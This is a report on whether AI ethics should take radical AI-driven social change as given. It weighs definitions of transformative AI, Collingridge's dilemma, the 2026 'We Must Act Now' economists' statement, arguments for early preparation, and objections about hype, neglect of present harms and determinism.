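# Whether AI ethics should assume that AI will transform society radically

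## What it means for AI ethics to assume radical change

AI ethics is the study of what people ought to do with artificial intelligence, including which systems to build, which uses to allow, and who should answer for the results. Much of the writing in this field starts from the premise that AI will remake the economy, politics and medicine. The presumption, as this report uses the term, is the view that AI ethics should take such radical change as given. Its supporters think that ethicists who wait for the change will be too late to shape it. Its critics think that nobody knows enough to assume the change will happen, and that assuming it draws attention away from harms people suffer now. Predictions differ widely, even on economic growth alone. *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) contrasts the economist Daron Acemoglu, who expects AI to add less than 2% to US output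 over ten years, with others who find it plausible that AI could push world growth above 30% a year.

AI ethics is distinct from AI governance and from AI ethics boards. AI governance is the practical side. Whittlestone and Clarke (2022), in *AI Challenges for Society and Ethics*, describe its role as taking steps that reduce the risk of harm while keeping the benefits of innovation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics* similarly distinguishes philosophical ethics from "AI policy", which covers regulation and standards but still often rests on ethical judgments. An AI ethics board is a standing body that advises or binds an organisation on the ethics of its AI work. Schuett, Reuel and Carlier (2023), in *How to design an AI ethics board*, give as examples Meta's Oversight Board, which makes binding decisions about content on Facebook and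 Instagram, and Microsoft's Aether committee, which advises the company's leadership.

A hospital board writing rules for software that reads mammograms might expect radiology in ten years to look much as it does today, with better tools. Its draft would require tests of error rates for each group of patients, a radiologist's signature on every result, and a rule about who pays when the software misses a tumour. An AI company's board writing a policy for the company's next model might expect AI to do most paid work within fifteen years. Its draft would cover who may order a shutdown, what the company owes to people whose wages disappear, and when to hold back a model that could give one government a decisive advantage over the rest.

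The drafts differ partly because the two boards have different jobs, but also because their members expect different things from AI. Hospital members who shared the company members' expectations would have to ask whether to keep training radiologists at all, and whether doctors will still decide on treatment. Company members who expected only better tools would write something close to a product-safety manual. A good part of each draft therefore depends on a forecast that the draft may not state.

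### Four senses of "assume"

The company's board could "assume" radical change in at least four senses. Its members may assert that the change will come, which is an unconditional forecast, a prediction of what will happen all things considered. They may suppose it only to work out what would follow, which gives a conditional forecast, a prediction of what will happen if a stated condition holds. They may act as if it were certain, by choosing plans that make sense only if it comes. Or they may give it a probability, such as one in ten by 2040.

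Members of the Singularity movement make the strongest claims of radical change. They expect accelerating technology to carry humanity past a point of no return, a position Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, call "strong transformationalism". Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and novelist, argued in 1983 that we could be more certain of the Singularity than of the technical process that would bring it about. The inventor Ray Kurzweil later called it our destiny. His version leaves so little for politics to decide that it comes close to technological determinism, the view that a technology's own properties fix its social effects. "Weak" transformationalists claim only that radical change is probable. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, for instance, made the outcome depend on current trends continuing and superintelligence proving feasible, both of which he thought likely but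 not guaranteed.

Economists can suppose that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists, and model the economy that would follow, while doubting that it is near. AGI means AI that matches or surpasses people across a wide range of tasks. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) is about the world after AGI, and it describes growth paths in that world as "radically assumption-sensitive". In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) deliberately separated supposing from predicting. They asked each respondent for an unconditional forecast of the US economy, then for forecasts under slow, moderate and rapid AI progress, and then for the probability of each scenario.

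A person can accept one sense of "assume" and reject another. A hypothetical economist might think there is an 80% chance that wages would stop being most people's main income if AI could do nearly all work, and a 10% chance that AI will be able to do that by 2050. Her probability that both will happen is then 8%. She can suppose radical change for the sake of argument and still refuse to assert that it will happen, without contradicting herself.

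People can prepare for radical change without acting as if it were certain. A hospital board that gives such change one chance in ten might keep its training posts for radiologists and review the number every two years. A board that acted as if the change were certain would close the posts now, and the hospital would be short of radiologists if the board turned out to be wrong. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) takes a position like the first board's. It holds that recent forecasts have moved earlier, and that this justifies serious contingency planning for transformative AI (AI that causes rapid, radical change in nearly every sector of society) but does not mean it is imminent. Someone can also assert that radical change will come and do nothing, perhaps because they believe no plan made today would survive it.

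The four are partly connected. Anyone who sincerely asserts that the change will come has to give it a high probability. But supposing that it will come is no evidence that it will, and a probability of 10% doesn't justify plans that make sense only if the change is certain. Much of the dispute over method is about whether ethicists make these mistaken inferences. Ethicists who study a technology before its effects appear, so as to shape its design and use, call their work anticipatory ethics. Critics call such work speculative ethics, meaning that it treats a merely possible future as if it were at hand. They accuse the ethicists of starting with a supposition and ending with a plan that makes sense only if the change is certain.

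### What would count as radical

The word "radical" is also unclear. In *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019) compared four earlier definitions of transformative AI and found all of them somewhat ambiguous, including one that relied on the phrase "radical changes in welfare, wealth or power". Their own definition starts with practically irreversible change, which no motivated group could undo with the knowledge and resources it has. They then classify such change by its breadth and extremity. Nuclear weapons permanently changed war but not most other parts of life (narrowly transformative), electricity changed almost every part of life (transformative), and the agricultural and industrial revolutions changed the measures of human progress themselves (radically transformative). These categories are helpful, but a board deciding in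 2035 whether AI had changed society radically would still need a criterion it could check against published information.

Some researchers define radical economic change by a rate of growth. In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, Davidson (2021) calls growth "explosive" when gross world product, the combined output of all countries, rises by more than 30% a year. Ajeya Cotra, his colleague at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, defined transformative AI as AI that drives growth of roughly 20–30% a year. Gross world product has grown by about 3% a year since 1900, according to Davidson's summary, *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, so growth at either rate would be obvious in the statistics.

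Growth rates can miss large changes, however. One side in Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?*, a magazine debate on explosive growth, points out that electricity, the chemical revolution and computers each transformed the material world while US growth stayed at around 2% a year. Employment is a second measure. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019), an expert survey, counts AI as transformative when it replaces people in at least half of economically useful work. That definition needs tightening, because people who lose one kind of work to machines have often found another, as the descendants of farm labourers did. It is safer to measure whether people still work and earn wages than how many tasks machines have taken over. Karger and colleagues use a figure of about 62% for the share of American adults who are in work or looking for it, and income surveys show how much of a household's money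 comes from wages. A reasonable marker of radical change, then, is that world output grows by at least 20% a year for several years, or that wages stop being the main income of most working-age households.

Politics has no single statistic of this kind, but we can check whether the people and bodies that could once remove or overrule the holders of power still can. For example, we can check whether a government that loses an election leaves office, and whether a company obeys a court that rules against it. Change is radical when AI lets a person, firm or state escape checks that used to hold, or when an AI system holds a position from which no elected body can dismiss it. A campaign tool that shifts two votes in a hundred doesn't qualify, even if it decides an election. This test can show that power has escaped its checks without showing that AI was the cause. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone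 make a related point that surveillance could permanently strengthen authoritarian governments against dissent, but that the outcome depends more on political factors than on technological ones.

Radical change in medicine could show up in healthy life expectancy or in who decides on care. Whittlestone and Clarke mention the possibility that AI might help researchers slow ageing and so greatly extend lifespans. Statisticians already estimate healthy life expectancy, the number of years a newborn can expect to live in good health, and a gain of ten years would be radical by most people's standards, though any exact threshold is somewhat arbitrary. If clinicians no longer chose treatments in most cases, and could not overrule the system that did, medicine would have changed radically even if lifespans stayed the same. Whittlestone and Clarke also describe a Google Health model that outperformed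 radiologists at predicting breast cancer risk from mammograms. This is a real advance, but it neither adds ten years of healthy life nor takes treatment decisions away from clinicians.

The speed of the change is a separate matter from its size. An economy that grows by 3% a year becomes ten times larger in about 78 years, while one that grows by 30% a year takes about nine. Three generations can adjust their schools, pensions and laws during the slower growth, whereas the faster growth is over before a child born at its start leaves primary school. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone define their three levels without mentioning timing, and list the timeframe among the questions for future research. They add that a change no larger than electricity's could still cause trouble if it came quickly, since entrepreneurs might struggle to find new uses for existing labour.

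The speed of change also depends on both the pace of research and diffusion, the spread of a technology into use by people, firms and institutions. Diffusion can lag far behind invention. Karger and colleagues told their respondents that the three scenarios described what AI could do by 2030, and that regulation, social norms or trouble with integration might delay its use. A person can therefore expect large effects and still reject the label "transformative AI", which by definition involves rapid change. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who regard AI as a normal technology, expect its effects to unfold over decades.

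### Who makes the presumption, and who does without it

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, published a statement in which leading AI researchers warned of the risk of human extinction. Less than two weeks later António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, cited the warning in support of proposals for global governance of AI. Fisher and Severini object that he presented the warning as the uniform assessment of experts, when experts were deeply divided. In their view, public debate routinely skips the prior question of whether AGI would transform society at all and asks only whether the transformation would be good or bad. Their complaint about the debate is fair, but it is perhaps hard on Guterres, since some probability of extinction is enough reason to take the warning seriously.

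*Anticipatory AI Ethics* (2025), by the philosopher Seth Lazar for the Knight First Amendment Institute, is a more mixed case. It opens by stating without qualification that AI is driving rapid societal transformation. But Lazar then declines to make all-things-considered predictions, asks what would follow if AI had certain capabilities, and claims only a "non-trivial prospect" of transformative AI within a decade. His argument relies on weaker senses of "assume" than his introduction does, so a critic who quotes only the introduction has not addressed his reasoning.

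Other work in AI ethics needs no forecast. In *Three Kinds of AI Ethics*, Ratti uses the term "ethics and AI" for studies that compare what a system does with society's existing norms. If mortgage software rejects applicants on unlawful grounds, the ethicist needs a norm against such exclusion and some knowledge of the outputs, but no prediction about AI's future. Ratti's longer example is a 2019 United Nations roadmap that evaluates AI against existing development goals and human rights and does not treat it as a unique technology. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) suggests that people who work in ethics and policy probably overestimate the impact of a new technology and underestimate how far current rules can reach. No measurement supports this judgment about the profession, but it is a reason to ask how much of AI ethics would remain if the forecast were wrong.

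### Which conclusions depend on it

One way to find out is to strike the premise of radical change from an argument and see whether the conclusion still follows.

The case against biased hiring tools doesn't depend on assuming radical change. Whittlestone and Clarke cite a system that Amazon developed to rank job candidates, which marked down applications containing evidence that the applicant was a woman. The argument against such a system needs only that fact and a norm of equal treatment, and it would hold even if AI never improved again. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone leave racial and gender bias out of their framework for transformation because societies have made progress against it and can reverse it to a significant degree. Leaving it out on this ground doesn't imply that it is less serious. Researchers showed early on that careless machine learning would discriminate, and Lazar credits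 them with having limited the actual harm. So one can do anticipatory ethics well without assuming that AI will transform society radically.

Most questions about privacy and liability also don't depend on how much AI changes society. A patient has a claim over her scans whatever happens to world output, and the hospital needs to know this year who pays for a missed tumour. Product liability law already covers some of these cases. The size of the change does matter for some privacy questions, since an argument about one clinic's records is different from an argument about a state that can watch everyone at once.

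The argument that AI will make it necessary to replace wages as the main source of income depends on assuming radical change. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) compares published growth scenarios. In the one based on Acemoglu's estimates, AI adds about 0.12% a year. In its AGI scenario, output growth rises from about 2% to 18% a year, and after a collapse in wages, labour earns no more than the capital that can perfectly substitute for it. If the first scenario is right, people displaced by AI need retraining and perhaps help with rent, but their displacement doesn't justify rebuilding the income system. If the second is right, retraining won't help much because there will be little work left to retrain for. Karger and colleagues report the same dependence in policy research, where slow and uneven adoption may favour targeted help for workers, while rapid,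 broad automation may require structural reform of taxation and redistribution. However, some people support the same policies for reasons unrelated to AI, such as wanting a universal basic income in order to end poverty.

Concentration of power lies between these. The companies with the largest market share already have the most data, computing power and research talent, and Whittlestone and Clarke describe how each of these helps them gain more of the others. This already justifies some concern from competition authorities. Whittlestone and Clarke add that if AI speeds up economic growth more than earlier technologies did, it might concentrate power more than we have ever seen. As the expected change gets larger, the case for concern gradually gets stronger and can justify stronger remedies, from ordinary merger control up to public control of the most capable systems.

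The sorting suggests a different kind of promise for each board. The hospital can test its mammogram software for bias without deciding which forecast is right, because the test is a robust measure, a policy that does acceptably well whether AI's effects turn out small or large. The company's promise to people who lose their wages could be a conditional commitment, a promise to take a stated action if a stated trigger is met. The markers above could serve as triggers, but not all of them would work well. Statisticians publish growth figures after the fact, and a board that waited for several years of 20% growth would be responding to a change that had already happened.

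## The argument for preparing now

The case for the presumption starts from a more modest claim, that ethicists should work on radical change before it comes. The argument for this claim has four premises and a conclusion:

1. AI may change society very greatly.
2. The change may come faster than institutions can adapt to it.
3. Early choices about AI are hard to reverse.
4. Some levers for influencing the outcome exist only early.
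5. Therefore ethicists should work on the change before it arrives.

The argument depends most on the premise about early levers. Suppose the AI company's board in the earlier example could limit its models, or share its profits with people who lose their wages, just as easily in 2040 as today. Then it should wait, however large the change might be, because it will know more in 2040. If a choice is permanent and the board can put it off, the permanence is another reason to wait. The board has a reason to act now only if it would lose something by waiting that it can't get back.

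The premise about speed is the weakest. It is hard to deny that AI may change society quickly, but the evidence that it will is mixed. The premise about early levers also depends partly on speed. If AI took fifty years to spread through the economy, a parliament elected every five years would have ten chances to correct its laws, and fewer levers would disappear before anyone understood the problem.

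### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, a scholar of science and technology studies, gave the classic account of why timing matters in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). To avoid a technology's harmful effects, people must know what they are and still be able to change the technology. Collingridge thought these two conditions rarely hold together, because a technology is easiest to change when people know least about its effects, and by the time they know more, changing it has become slow and expensive. Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, retells Collingridge's example of the car. In 1908 people could easily have changed how cars were designed and used, but nobody could have predicted the air pollution or the trouble with lead in petrol. Now anyone can see the harm, but changing the car means changing many other things that have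 come to depend on it. *Social Control of Technological Risks* adds that change is also politically difficult by the time a technology's harms are known, because groups with an interest in keeping it have grown up around it.

Collingridge's dilemma is as much a reason against acting early as for it, although people often cite it in support of early action. Collingridge thought that people know too little at the early stage to justify controlling a technology, and that trying to predict its effects is hopeless. He recommended decisions whose mistakes people can discover quickly and correct cheaply. Genus and Stirling (2018), in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, point out that he also proposed remedies that later writers have neglected, such as keeping several technical options open and making a technology's performance less sensitive to error. A hospital board could follow this advice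 by renting its mammogram software on a one-year contract and keeping enough radiologists to read the scans without it.

Spare radiologists cost money, though, and the board can't decide how many to keep without some idea of how often the software will fail and how badly. Croy objects to Collingridge on these grounds, arguing that nobody can say how much correctability is worth having without making some predictions. Croy thinks the dilemma is less severe than it looks because people are seldom as ignorant as they were in 1908. In 1990 people couldn't foresee all the effects of electric cars, but they could forecast them much more accurately than anyone in 1908 could forecast those of the car. Ethicists writing about AI in 2026 are also partly informed. They can already watch people using language models, but they can't yet tell how the models will affect employment.

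### Lazar's four conditions in 2026

Seth Lazar argues that ethicists have especially good reason to look ahead when technical progress is fast, the gap between a research discovery and its use across society could be short, the possible outcomes range from very good to very bad, and people can influence which outcome they get. In April 2025, he thought AI met three of these conditions, but he called it contentious whether the gap could be short.

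The evidence for fast progress is stronger than it was when he wrote. Daron Acemoglu, the Nobel laureate known for low estimates of AI's effect on output, told Guggenheim (2026), in *AI's Economic Reckoning*, that the acceleration in late 2025 and early 2026 had surprised him. He thought AI agents had become much better at coding and other simple cognitive tasks. He also praised AI's mathematical proofs in an August interview with Lichtenberg (2026), in *Nobel laureate Daron Acemoglu says AI and liberal democracy share the same crisis*. Acemoglu has no product to sell and has long criticised the hype, so his testimony is stronger evidence here than a company's.

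Lazar argues that the gap will be short because the companies doing or financing frontier research also control the software that every sector depends on. Microsoft can put a new OpenAI model into its Copilot assistant with an update, and billions of people could have such a model without installing anything. But use at work seems to have spread more slowly. Acemoglu told Lichtenberg that there was little evidence of wide adoption beyond coding, and that employment in customer service had barely moved. According to The Decoder's *Nobel laureates and AI leaders warn the window to prepare...* (2026), no study had yet shown a significant effect on the labour market as a whole. It also describes a Federal Reserve Board study that found growth in US programming jobs had nearly halved since ChatGPT's launch, leaving roughly 500,000 fewer jobs than expected over three years. Another study found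 that the slump for programmers and writers began months before ChatGPT came out.

*We are driving in the fog* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes a comparison of five measures of how "exposed" jobs are to AI, made by Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo. The measures based on what AI could do gave systematically higher results than those based on what workers use it for. Slok attributes this to the higher measures ignoring whether anyone has adopted the technology or would find it worth the cost. This gap between what AI could do and how it is used is close to the one in Lazar's condition, and it was still wide in mid-2026.

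Lazar's examples concern how quickly companies can release a model, whereas Acemoglu is discussing how quickly employers reorganise work around it. Release alone is enough for some harms. If a new model makes it easier to break into computer networks, attackers can use it the day it comes out, even against a hospital that hasn't adopted AI. Workers, however, lose their wages only after employers change how they operate. Lazar's condition therefore looks right for network security, but the evidence doesn't yet support it for most jobs.

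The range of possible outcomes is still wide. beSpacific's *We Must Act Now* (2026) relays a Wall Street Journal survey of 16 leading economists, in which half expected AI to cause no net change in jobs, five expected losses and three expected growth. Economists could disagree about the direction of an effect they all thought was small, so this isn't quite the kind of disagreement Lazar means. But the size of the effect is also in dispute. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, wrote in July 2026 that the impact of artificial general intelligence would perhaps be ten times that of the Industrial Revolution. Acemoglu expects a far smaller effect. Nobody has shown that either is wrong, so a careful planner has to allow for both.

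Lazar points out that ethicists of cloning could do little more than advise on whether scientists should proceed, while people who build AI agents can design the agents themselves to be safer. Governments had fewer tools in place. Paul Lekas, of a software industry association, told Guggenheim in July 2026 that the United States had no established process or organisation for assessing models before release. Many senior Democrats privately preferred to hold back legislative text on frontier AI until the next Congress. If governments need a testing body and setting one up takes years, they have a reason to start early.

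### "We Must Act Now"

Economists made a public version of the argument on 13 July 2026, in a statement called "We Must Act Now". Erik Brynjolfsson, Ajay Agrawal, Anton Korinek and Tom Cunningham organised it. The organisers' announcement, Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026), reports that more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including 16 Nobel laureates, had signed the statement by the day of its release. Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026) reports that the number was approaching 2,000 two days later.

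The signatories make only tentative claims about the future. They write that AI "may become radically more powerful over the next 10 years" and that this "could" transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, in far less time, with risks such as large-scale job displacement and opportunities such as major gains in living standards. Only the last sentence is firm. In it, the signatories write that economists, policymakers and technology leaders "must act now", both by studying what transformative AI would do to the economy and by setting up guardrails, institutions and incentives that steer it "in a direction that complements humans and benefits society". The subtitle, "A Statement on AI's Transformation of the Economy", is less careful than the text because it treats the transformation as settled.

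To get from "may" to "must", the signatories need a reason not to wait. Korinek, an economist at the University of Virginia on leave at the AI company Anthropic, offered one in the organisers' announcement. He argued that societies had decades to adapt to steam, electricity and computers but may have only a few years to adapt to AI, so "waiting for certainty means arriving too late". He is right that governments shouldn't wait for certainty, but they could wait for somewhat better evidence, such as another year of data on adoption, and still act long before they were certain. Whether they can safely wait a year depends on which policy options they would lose in the meantime, and the statement doesn't identify any.

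Acemoglu signed despite his low growth estimates, but he told Guggenheim that he still found it unrealistic to expect AI agents to do 40% or 50% of entry-level jobs within a couple of years, a forecast he attributed to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. He did accept that AI could do 10% of tasks or jobs within ten years, and thought the disruption would be huge. Guggenheim's summary describes this as 10% job displacement, which is a stronger claim, since employers don't replace everyone whose work a machine could do.

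Acemoglu also explained his decision to sign in a post, which the economics blogger Noah Smith (2026) quotes in *We must do something. This is something. Therefore, we must do this*. He felt unable to sign the first version and helped to revise it. He agreed most with the ending, which is about steering AI to complement humans, something he had advocated for over a decade. His main reason for signing therefore predates the recent acceleration and would still hold if growth stayed low. Since someone can expect modest growth and still want people to act now, the signatures shouldn't all be counted as forecasts of a transformation larger than the Industrial Revolution.

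Several critics attacked the statement's last sentence. John Cochrane, of Stanford's Hoover Institution, objected that policymakers would be acting before they had any idea what they were doing, and was glad nobody had tried to steer the steam engine. Smith refused to sign because the statement names no policies, and he didn't want to endorse whatever the organisers proposed next. Mordecai Kurz, a Stanford economist, did sign, but told Guggenheim that the text was too weak because it gives governments no principle to follow.

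Smith also thinks steering is close to impossible. James Watt couldn't have predicted most uses of steam power in 1765, so he couldn't have known whether his engine would create more jobs than it destroyed. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the inventors of modern AI, predicted that radiologists would disappear within a few years, but their hiring and pay went up. Smith adds that employment among young Americans is about where it was before ChatGPT, so it might be best to do nothing on the economic side.

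Smith's historical cases are a strong argument against officials picking lines of research by guessing at their effect on wages, but a much weaker one against the call, in the other half of the sentence, for people to understand the economics. His employment figures are also about existing AI, while the signatories were writing about AI that may be radically more powerful. And he makes an exception for security, where he agrees that people must act.

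Andrew McAfee (2026), in *Why I Didn't Sign the AI Open Letter*, doubts that AI will transform the economy within a few years. He objects to building new guardrails before anyone knows what the effects will be, because existing institutions may be enough. His redraft of the letter keeps the call to understand the economics but replaces the guardrails with "the capabilities needed to respond quickly and effectively" to whatever AI brings. This is also a form of preparation, rather close to what Collingridge recommended, so McAfee and the signatories disagree more about what to prepare than about whether to prepare. A reader commented on the post that, after well over a decade, Congress still hasn't dealt with the harm social media does to children. If the reader is right, a government that wants to respond quickly to AI will have to build that ability in advance.

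### What cannot wait

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) make the strongest philosophical version of the argument in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*. By "intelligence explosion" they mean a period in which AI takes over much of the work of research and technology advances far faster than before. They devote a section to the objection that people should leave most problems to the future, when much better AI will be available to help.

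MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that AI research effort grows about 25-fold a year, while human research effort grows by at most 4%. AI research effort grows this fast because the computing power needed to run a model of given ability falls roughly tenfold each year, while the computing power available for running models grows 2.5 times. If those rates held, AI would do less than 0.2% as much research as humans two years before it drew level with them, about 4% as much one year before, and 24 times as much one year after. Anyone who waited to prepare until AI visibly affected research would have very little time left. They conclude that AI would probably drive a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years. They acknowledge that the trends may stop before then, and that progress would speed up less in fields that need slow experiments, such as drug development.

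People and institutions would not speed up to match. At ten times the historical pace, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, believed that a decision made within 24 hours would have been quite different and much riskier.

Some people who expect superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans) would work only on alignment, the problem of making AI pursue the aims people intend, and leave everything else to the aligned system. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept this for some problems. People have little reason to search for new drugs themselves if AI will soon do it much better. But other problems arise before superintelligence does. A small group could use AI of intermediate ability to seize a country, and a later superintelligence couldn't restore the balance of power if it was under that group's control.

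Other opportunities to prepare close before the problems they address arrive. Diplomats are setting norms on autonomous weapons now, and such norms can last for decades. The last major agreement on outer space has stood for nearly 60 years with almost no changes. Treaties also take years to negotiate. Politicians and chief executives often stay in office for years, so whoever holds power when the intelligence explosion begins may hold it throughout.

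The most interesting of these opportunities exists only while nobody knows who will win the race to superintelligence. The United States and China could each promise now to respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits if it wins. Each would prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's power and resources to a 20% chance of controlling all of them. Once one of them has won, it has no reason to share. Ignorance of the outcome makes this agreement possible, and better information would remove the incentive to agree, whereas Collingridge treated early ignorance as an obstacle to control. This is the best support for acting early that I can find among these arguments, but it depends on promises that the winner can't simply break, and MacAskill and Moorhouse concede that such promises are very hard to make credible.

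MacAskill and Moorhouse think an intelligence explosion is more likely than not this century, and could well start in the next ten years. They also accept that it may never happen, and that today's AI methods could turn out no more important than the personal computer or the internet. They would prepare anyway, because much of the preparation would waste little if it proved unnecessary. For example, a company can promise to add safeguards if its model passes a danger threshold. Until then, it pays only for designing and running the tests. They compare preparation to home insurance, which has to be bought before a fire starts.

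Some of their other suggestions demand much more. They want governments to ensure that data centres are spread across democratic countries, and they discuss speeding up AI progress now so that the explosion is less abrupt. A government that sped up progress and turned out to be wrong could not undo it. The insurance comparison supports the measures on their list that demand little, but the more demanding ones need a separate defence.

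### How much the argument supports

The word "may" in the first two premises has to mean a real possibility, or the argument would justify preparing for anything imaginable. The evidence from 2026 is enough to make radical change a real possibility. Progress has surprised a leading sceptic, and economists who disagree about almost everything else will not rule out a very large change. A real possibility of a very large loss can justify some spending even when the loss is unlikely.

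How much a board should do depends on how much money and effort the measure requires, whether the board can undo it, and whether the chance to take it will disappear. The AI company's board can decide this year who may order a shutdown, since the decision requires little of either and is easy to revise. It also has good reason to seek an agreement with its rivals on sharing gains before any company is clearly ahead. The hospital board can consider how the hospital would manage if software took over most diagnosis, while continuing to train radiologists.

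The argument for preparing does not require the presumption, under which ethicists would assume that radical change will happen. MacAskill and Moorhouse themselves favour measures that would be good across many possible futures.

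## Objections about hype, neglect of present harms and determinism

Ethicists who work on radical change before it happens might do harm, even if they never call the change certain. In *Anticipatory AI Ethics*, Lazar answers several objections to this work, including that it amplifies hype, draws attention away from harms people suffer now, and rests on technological determinism. Hype and neglect are possible effects of the work, so they would matter even if the forecast of radical change proved right. Determinism would be a mistake in the reasoning behind the forecast.

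### Hype

AI companies gain when investors and customers believe that AI will change everything. Suppose a vendor tells a hospital's board that its software will replace radiologists within five years. An ethicist then repeats the forecast to the board, arguing that the hospital therefore owes its radiologists retraining. She means to protect them, but if she took the forecast from the vendor's publicity, the board has learned nothing new about the software. The board will probably still believe the forecast more, because she has nothing to sell.

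Lee Vinsel, a professor of science, technology and society at Virginia Tech, uses the term "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts the seller's account of how powerful a technology is but warns of harm where the seller promises benefits. VICE's *Big Tech Wants You to Think AI Will Kill Us All* applies the idea to predictions of human extinction, and suggests that people who say a technology could ruin us tend to be selling something.

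In *The mechanisms of AI hype and its planetary and social costs*, Markelius, Wright and colleagues (2024) extend the charge of hype to calls for slower AI development, even well-intentioned ones. But they define hype as a worldwide fixation on AI and leave aside whether the fixation is out of proportion to what AI can do. By that definition, anyone who writes about AI adds to the hype, including its critics. The charge counts against the presumption only if hype means claiming more for AI than the evidence supports.

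AI researchers have made overly optimistic predictions before. Markelius and colleagues recall that Herbert Simon, a pioneer of the field, once predicted that machines would be able to do any work a man can do within twenty years. In 1967 Marvin Minsky, another pioneer, expected the problem of creating AI to be mostly solved within a generation. Both were wrong, and funding dried up when the technology disappointed. But Markelius and colleagues also list the personal computer, the smartphone and the internet among the heavily promoted technologies that did change society, so heavy promotion is poor evidence of whether a technology will do so.

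In *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Vincent Müller suspects that ethicists overestimate new technologies, which gives them a reason to discount their own forecasts. But he was writing in April 2020, well before ChatGPT, and about new technologies in general, so his remark doesn't show how much to discount a forecast about AI. He also opens the article by saying that AI will be "of major importance for the development of humanity". And he describes the opposite fault, in which companies and governments talk about ethics to protect their image and then carry on as before. An ethicist could help companies that sell AI by asking too little of them, as well as by believing too many of their claims.

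Some critics test warnings of an existential threat from AI by three criteria from the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas. In his theory, someone who speaks to reach an understanding, rather than to get her way, claims that what she says is true, that she means it, and that it is right by norms she shares with her listeners. The critics conclude that the warnings fail all three tests. They think a machine more intelligent than people is a confused idea, because human intelligence depends on having a body and living among others. They suspect company leaders of issuing warnings to make their products look powerful. And they object that the warnings assume a Western and largely utilitarian ethics that many of the people affected don't share.

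The argument about truth matters least here, since wages could collapse even if the software that did most paid work wasn't intelligent in the philosophers' sense. The argument about rightness applies to people who rank the survival of far-future generations above nearly everything else, and the presumption doesn't require that ranking. The suspicion about truthfulness is more serious. Jecker, Atuire and colleagues (2024), in *AI and the falling sky*, note that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has publicly worried that his own company's technology could endanger humanity. They add that some conflicts of interest work subconsciously, so a company leader can be sincere and still biased. But a biased speaker may be right, and even if we disregard every company leader, we still have independent testimony such as Acemoglu's about recent progress.

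It is also unclear whether warnings about AI increase investment in it. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, report that funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold from its 2022 level, to $25.2 billion. They find no evidence that talk of existential risk caused this, and think a simpler explanation is that ChatGPT caused both the investment and the warnings. This is a plausible account of how the boom started, but the warnings could still have added to it, though it would be hard to measure how much.

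The hype objection therefore works best against ethicists who assert, on a seller's authority, that radical change will come. They can meet it by tracing each forecast to its origin and counting a vendor and everyone who quotes the vendor as one source. The objection is much weaker against ethicists who only suppose the change. "If software could replace radiologists, the hospital would owe them retraining" gives the vendor no support as long as the hospital's board remembers the "if". The philosopher Alfred Nordmann thinks people tend to forget it in such arguments. Lazar's reply also helps, because he considers only possible futures that people can understand reasonably well from what they know about AI now, which excludes the sellers' more distant promises.

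### Neglect of present harms

Vinsel also criticises what scholars choose to study. According to NEPC's *Start Where the Pain Is*, a post from an American education-policy centre, he thinks progressive academics often denounce the harms of technology in public but research the latest hyped inventions, which few people use yet and which haven't hurt anyone. The same complaint applies to ethicists who spend a year studying the end of wage labour while a nearby hospital uses software that nobody has tested for bias.

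Jecker and colleagues argue that the risk of extinction grabs headlines and so diverts attention from present harms, which ethicists might neglect. In a preliminary study, the language model GPT-4 gave different diagnoses and recommended different treatments depending on the patient's race or gender. In Mozambique, about 90% of people had no internet access, according to a 2018 report. The average household there generates no digital data, so developers who train systems on digital data leave such households out.

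Jecker and colleagues don't measure whether warnings of extinction distract people from present harms, and one of their own figures fits this claim badly. In 2023, when such warnings were often in the news, the journal *Nature* polled 1,600 scientists about AI tools in research. Most respondents were still worried about immediate problems, with 58% saying that the tools could entrench bias in data and 55% that they could make fraud easier. The poll was only about science, so it isn't conclusive. Jecker and colleagues still want ethicists to consider extinction, alongside present harms and other great dangers such as nuclear war and antimicrobial resistance.

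In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper for the advocacy organisation AlgorithmWatch, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) argue that longtermism, and not only media coverage, may lead people to neglect present harms. They define longtermism as the idea that effects on the far future should dominate our decisions. Suppose a safety project has a 1% chance of preventing a disaster that would kill a trillion future people. Its expected benefit is ten billion lives, which is more than the number of people alive today. No measure against biased hiring or wrongful arrest could have so large an expected benefit, even if it were certain to work. Loi and colleagues accept that research on present harms and research on distant harms could in principle inform each other, but they think people who calculate in this way will always put present harms second.

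This is a good objection to anyone who sets priorities by that calculation alone, but it doesn't apply to everyone who expects radical change. The AI company's board was worried about today's workers. It can care about them without giving any weight to trillions of future people, and it can also hold that some rights shouldn't be traded away to benefit a larger number of people.

Loi and colleagues also mention that Open Philanthropy has directed $336 million to AI safety research. Whether this money came at the expense of work on present harms depends on how the donors would otherwise have spent it. Donors who care most about human extinction might have spent it on preventing pandemics, in which case work on algorithmic bias lost no funding.

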